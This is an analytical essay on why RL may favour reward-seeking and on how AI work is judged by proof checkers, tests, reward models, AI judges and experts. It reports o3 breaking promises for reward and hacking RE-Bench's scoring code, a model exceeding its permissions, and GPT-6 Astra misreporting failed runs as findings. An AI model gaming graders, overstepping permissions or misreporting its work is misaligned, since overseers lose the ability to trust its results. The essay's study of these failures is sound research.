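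*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis.

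Training in more environments could help a general strategy overtake habits that each work in only one. Suppose each such habit starts out 10,000 times as common as the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward, and each of 100 training steps makes any successful strategy 1.2 times as common. With a single environment, both grow for all 100 steps, so the habit stays 10,000 times as common. With ten environments and ten steps in each, each habit grows for only ten steps, while the general strategy still grows for all 100 if its gains in one environment carry over to the rest. The general strategy then ends up about 1,300 times as common as any one habit.

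This is a problem for the argument from broad coverage, because adding more kinds of task is the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson. The remedy helps if the wrong lesson fails on some of the new tasks, as running to the right does once the coin moves. But a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what each grader wants scores well on all of them. Honesty can also score well across many environments, but only if the graders consistently reward it.

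These findings support part of Soares's view. The late version of o3 had presumably learned about promises from the same human text as the early version, yet it was much more willing to break one when it believed the grader would reward this. So an early understanding of human values doesn't guarantee that those values will still control behaviour after a lot of RL. But the goal doesn't look like a free parameter, because RL seems to have pulled it towards whatever the grader rewards, and developers have some control over what the grader rewards.

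Optimists can point out that the o3 versions had no safety training, and that the late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. OpenAI also reports that using RL to reward beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly. But good behaviour that depends on a grader may not last when there is no grader, or when the model believes the grader can't detect a problem.

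None of this directly shows whether values or abilities extend further. Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs but not the tasks, and the choice between keeping and breaking a promise is a very old one. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. Nobody has measured whether a reward-seeking model is more likely to propose new harmful plans. If such a model ran the hospital's bookings, it might treat patients fairly as long as it expected someone to check for fairness. If it expected the hospital to check only the length of the list, it could understand why postponing the same patient ten times was unfair and do it anyway.

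## Judging new work by familiar standards of success

Checking a model's work helps only if the judge can tell good work from bad, and most judges learned how from ordinary examples. Developers train reward models on typical answers, programmers write tests with typical programs in mind, and mathematicians learn to referee by reading other mathematicians' proofs. A new plan or proof can therefore be off-distribution for its judge even when the request was ordinary.

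### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have this weakness. It has no training data and applies the same rules to every step, whether the step comes from a textbook or is new, so Lean could check the Riemann proof before mathematicians understood it. Apart from bugs in the checker, the main risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think.

This happens easily when a language model writes the statement. Porto had a model translate theorems from ten articles into Lean, leaving out the proofs. Seven of the translations compiled, but only four matched the original theorem when Porto compared them by hand. During development, Porto found five ways for a file to compile without stating the theorem:

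- The file is empty.
- A definition is a placeholder. One file concerned congruent numbers, which are the areas of right-angled triangles whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. Its definition made every number congruent.
- The definitions are right, but the theorem is missing.
- A definition contains "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing part.
- The theorem is an "if and only if" claim, but the file covers only one direction.

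Porto added a safeguard after discovering each problem, but it didn't catch the next one. The sample is tiny, and all four faithful translations came from articles that Porto had also used to choose the model, so the usual success rate may be lower.

Famous problems are safer because people can write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem since 1939, with a language model's help. According to Porto, the counterexample passed checks in Lean and a similar system within hours, against a statement of the conjecture written in advance.

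Practical goals rarely have a formal statement that fully captures them. Suppose a hospital asks for a booking schedule with a proof that nobody on the waiting list waits more than 18 weeks. A schedule that deletes people from the list after 17 weeks meets this requirement, and the proof checker Lean would correctly accept the proof. Somebody still has to notice that the requirement leaves out the deleted patients.

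### Test suites

A test suite also applies fixed rules, but it covers only the cases its writers thought of. A program that gives the wrong result for 1% of inputs has about a 61% chance of passing 50 randomly chosen tests, but less than a 1% chance of passing 500. Adding tests therefore catches ordinary mistakes, but a program that looks up the expected answers can pass any number of tests.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 instead wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timing. The test's designers had planned for slow or incorrect programs, but not for one that searched the scoring software.

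On a broader set of software tasks, o3 cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts. METR thought the rate was lower than on RE-Bench probably because o3 could read the full scoring code there but not in the other tasks. If so, the rate depends as much on what the model can see as on its dispositions.

Newer models may behave better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures overreach rather than cheating on tests. OpenAI based it on a known incident, so the 0% may not apply to kinds of overreach not yet seen.

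### Correct answers marked wrong

An unforeseen answer can also be good. Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test in which the model acts as an airline's customer service agent. A customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the expected response is a refusal. Claude noticed that the policy did allow the customer to upgrade to a different cabin and then change the flight. The test scored this as a failure because its designers hadn't thought of it.

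Claude's upgrade and o3's trick both used a method that the test's designers had missed, but people would react differently to seeing what each model did. Nobody who wanted a faster program would accept o3's code, whereas an airline might be happy to sell an upgrade. The airline might also have intended that basic economy passengers couldn't change their flights, in which case Claude found a loophole. The written policy doesn't settle this, and Anthropic acknowledged that similar behaviour could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

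Even answers worked out by experts can be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search. It first seemed to get several more wrong, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

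As models improve, they should be right more often when they disagree with an expert. Suppose an expert's answers are wrong 4% of the time. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, and its errors are independent of the expert's, the model is right in only about 14% of their disagreements. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, it is right in about two thirds of them, so always siding with the expert would be wrong more often than right.

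Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions the experts corrected. The errors were found only because Astra's answers disagreed with the experts', so if an expert and a model made the same mistake, it would still be in the answer key. Such shared mistakes are more likely because some of the experts used AI tools to solve their problems.

The physics problems had new answers but called for known techniques, so they were fairly easy to judge. Once the experts looked again, they could follow the calculation and find their mistake. An answer that depended on a new method would have been harder to check.

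### Reward models

Because reward models are learned, they can misjudge new outputs. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models to choose the better of two answers, then tested them on 69 changes of task or style. Some did well. One trained to judge answers to Python programming questions chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

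The researchers then wrote examples to find out what the models had learned. In a simplified version of one, the user asks for an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, "even though if you did you would receive $100". The reward models often preferred the answer that broke the instruction and earned the money. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned to recognise text that resembles writing on the internet, where people usually want $100. On 6 of the 15 hardest changes, even methods designed to help did about as badly as guessing, or worse.

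The reward models also usually scored the more predictable answer higher. This helps on ordinary questions, where the predictable answer is often correct, but it puts good new plans at a disadvantage. After RL, overrated answers become a bigger problem than underrated ones, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

These were 2023 models, and most of the tests changed the questions as well as the answers. A later study, *reWordBench* (2025), found that the accuracy of leading reward models still fell substantially, sometimes to well below chance, when researchers altered the text in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. If small changes of wording can lower accuracy that much, it is hard to trust a reward model's score for a plan unlike any it has seen.

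### AI judges

Developers increasingly use ordinary language models to judge answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported in 2024 that these models give higher scores than people do to text the models find predictable, even when they didn't write it. This may explain why models often favour their own work, which is nearly always predictable to them.

Whether a new plan is marked down for being unfamiliar depends on which model judges it. Suppose RL has taught a model to propose the hospital's overbooking scheme, which the base model would almost never write. A judge similar to the base model may mark the scheme down for being strange, even if it is good. The RL-trained model would find nothing strange about its own scheme. A developer who uses the same model to propose and judge plans therefore avoids the unfair penalty, but also gets no warning that a plan is unusual.

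More capable models don't seem to be less biased judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater ability didn't reduce a model's preference for its own output and sometimes increased it. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, models also favoured their own output over better human work.

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found a much smaller effect. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models from their own family or with the same trained character, although a judge's character did affect its scores. These results may not conflict, because Garg's judges compared stories by different AI models, which may all be fairly predictable to one another, while Epoch AI's models compared their own work with a person's.

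AI judges can also find real mistakes in proofs. *SnapJudge* (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol score the severity of problems in proofs from papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Some proofs came from withdrawn papers in which human reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and reviewers had described the others as correct. Given one proof of each kind, the model rated the flawed one worse 81% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which proofs to read first, but not to accept a proof without reading it.

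A judge given a reference proof can reject a correct proof for being different. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had language models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* without seeing the original proofs. An AI judge then compared the results with a classic English translation. In three runs with Claude Opus 4.6, the judge marked 29 of 1,395 proofs as wrong. Human experts found that three of the 29 were correct, and that the judge had rejected them because it relied on the human version. The experts checked only a sample of the proofs that the judge had accepted, so it may also have accepted some incorrect ones.

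AI reviewers can already compete with people at reviewing ordinary research. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors and an AI judge compared reviews of unpublished papers. In most cases, both preferred the AI's review to one by a well-paid expert. The editors' agreement suggests that the result isn't just an AI favouring AI writing. But a review can seem thorough and helpful without identifying the paper's most important mistake.

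### Human experts

Experts have judged AI proofs most systematically in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved themselves but not published. In February 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at the first ten. Its chief scientist said six had a high chance of being correct, Scientific American reported. Six days after the company posted its attempts, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to at least five. The company had thought its solution to problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading First Proof's official comments and outside mathematicians' analysis.

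OpenAI's researchers and the experts advising them mistook a wrong proof for a correct one, but other experts corrected them within a week. They could do this because the proof was public, many people wanted to read it, and the people who set the problem already had a solution.

The organisers made the second round more formal. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited about 30 specialists to referee 39 solutions from four AI systems. At least two referees read each solution, without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only corrections too simple to need checking. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system.

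One of the accepted proofs used a new approach to a problem about randomly evolving systems. It differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. So experts can recognise a good argument they weren't expecting, at least in their own field.

Many of the rejected solutions covered the routine parts meticulously but gave little detail on the hardest steps. Some justified a crucial claim by appeal to "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. Readers may see care in the routine parts as a sign that the whole proof is careful. This habit is reasonable with human authors but misleading with these solutions.

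Reading such proofs also takes a lot of effort. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading them is a "painful, thankless task". According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the third round, in October 2026, took this effort into account. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for submitting nothing. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct. One system submitted nothing for five of the ten problems. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven.

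An AI proof's style may also be unfamiliar to the people judging it. Li and colleagues compared which earlier results each proof of a Euclidean proposition cites. For two proofs with citation sets A and B, the similarity is

J = (number of results in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

Two proofs of the same proposition by Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 between an AI proof and the human one. About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs were to definitions, postulates and other basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. The models tended to build an argument from the basics where the human text cited a later theorem.

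The study doesn't show that people find these proofs harder to judge, because it didn't time or test any readers. It also compared them with only one human text. Two human authors might differ from each other just as much, and the human text often leaves basic assumptions unstated, whereas the models had to list everything they used. However, all three models' proofs were longer on average than the human ones, so a referee would at least have more to read.

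### An audit of ten AI proofs

Reviewers of AI proofs can also report mistakes that aren't there. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments, available by late August, of the ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August. No error that these assessments reported in a main result has stood up to later checks.

In one early assessment, reviewers did claim to have found an error in a proof about quantum games. The formula they disputed used a W with a bar over it for the probability of failing a round. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, leaving the symbol for the probability of success. The reviewers' objection was correct for the altered formula, but they withdrew it after looking at the original page.

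One reviewer of another proof asked for minor revisions and a second asked for major ones, because several difficult passages were too compressed to check. Neither found a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, which seems fairer than calling the proof right or wrong.

Other mathematicians have since provided a different kind of check on OpenAI's work. One proved a stronger version of OpenAI's result about how hard it is to find the nearest point in a grid-like structure. If that proof is correct and uses the same definitions, OpenAI's weaker result must also be true, even if OpenAI's own proof has a gap.

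The audit also has limits. The people who conducted it aren't independent, because they helped write some of the assessments, including the one with the missing bar. The 18 documents don't represent 18 separate reviewers, and nobody reconstructed all ten proofs in full. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of the main results, which makes serious errors less likely, but people still had to compare the Lean statements with the published theorems and judge whether the methods were as new as they seemed. For one result, reviewers thought the mathematics was very probably correct but wanted more credit given to the existing tools it used.

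### Is judging easier than producing?

First Proof provides some support for the optimists' claim that judging work is easier than producing it. One problem in the second round took its authors four to five months of serious work, while the referees graded all 39 submissions at a two-day meeting. The difference in effort is large, even though the referees had help that real research doesn't provide, because the organisers already had a human solution to every problem.

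Skill at producing answers doesn't guarantee good judgement, though. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the physics problems, but Chandra and colleagues say, from impression rather than measurement, that current AI agents have poor taste in choosing new ones and dwell on details that people find uninteresting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives a clearer example. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their text too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

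Yudkowsky makes a stronger objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that a very capable AI's plans would work through parts of the world that people don't understand, so people couldn't predict a plan's consequences by reading it. He also argues that any plan simple enough for people to check fully would be too weak to protect the world from other dangerous AIs. In one of his examples, someone from the eleventh century examines the complete design of an air conditioner but can't predict that it will blow cold air, because they don't know how pressure affects temperature.

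Someone who couldn't tell from the air conditioner's design what it would do could still switch it on and feel the cold air. Similarly, the commentators who couldn't see why AlphaGo's move 37 was good could still see who won the game. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for a plan that people can neither understand nor safely try, such as one that takes effect everywhere at once. It is much weaker for the hospital plan, which managers can test on one ward.

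How easy a plan is to judge also depends on what is claimed about it. Finding a timetable that fits 200 operations into a week without any clashes may be very hard, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. A claim that no such timetable exists can be much harder to check, because it covers every possible timetable. One successful trial supports the claim that a plan will shorten the list, much as a finished timetable shows that one exists. The claim that the plan won't seriously harm anyone is more like the claim that no timetable exists.

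A harm is often easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Developers can therefore have a second model search for problems and ask people to judge only what it finds. Suppose 30% of plans have a serious flaw, and the second model finds 80% of these flaws without raising false alarms. If it finds nothing wrong with a plan, the chance of a flaw falls to about 8%. But if it finds only 30% of the flaws in unfamiliar plans, the chance for those plans falls only to about 23%. Before relying on a search that finds nothing, people need to know how well it works on unfamiliar plans.

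Trying the plan has a similar limitation. A three-month trial on one ward would show whether the list got shorter, but it wouldn't show that people with insecure jobs were giving up on their operations unless somebody counted them. If such patients normally drop out 5% of the time and the plan raises this to 15%, the hospital would need about 140 of them under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. So somebody has to suspect before the trial starts that these patients might lose out.
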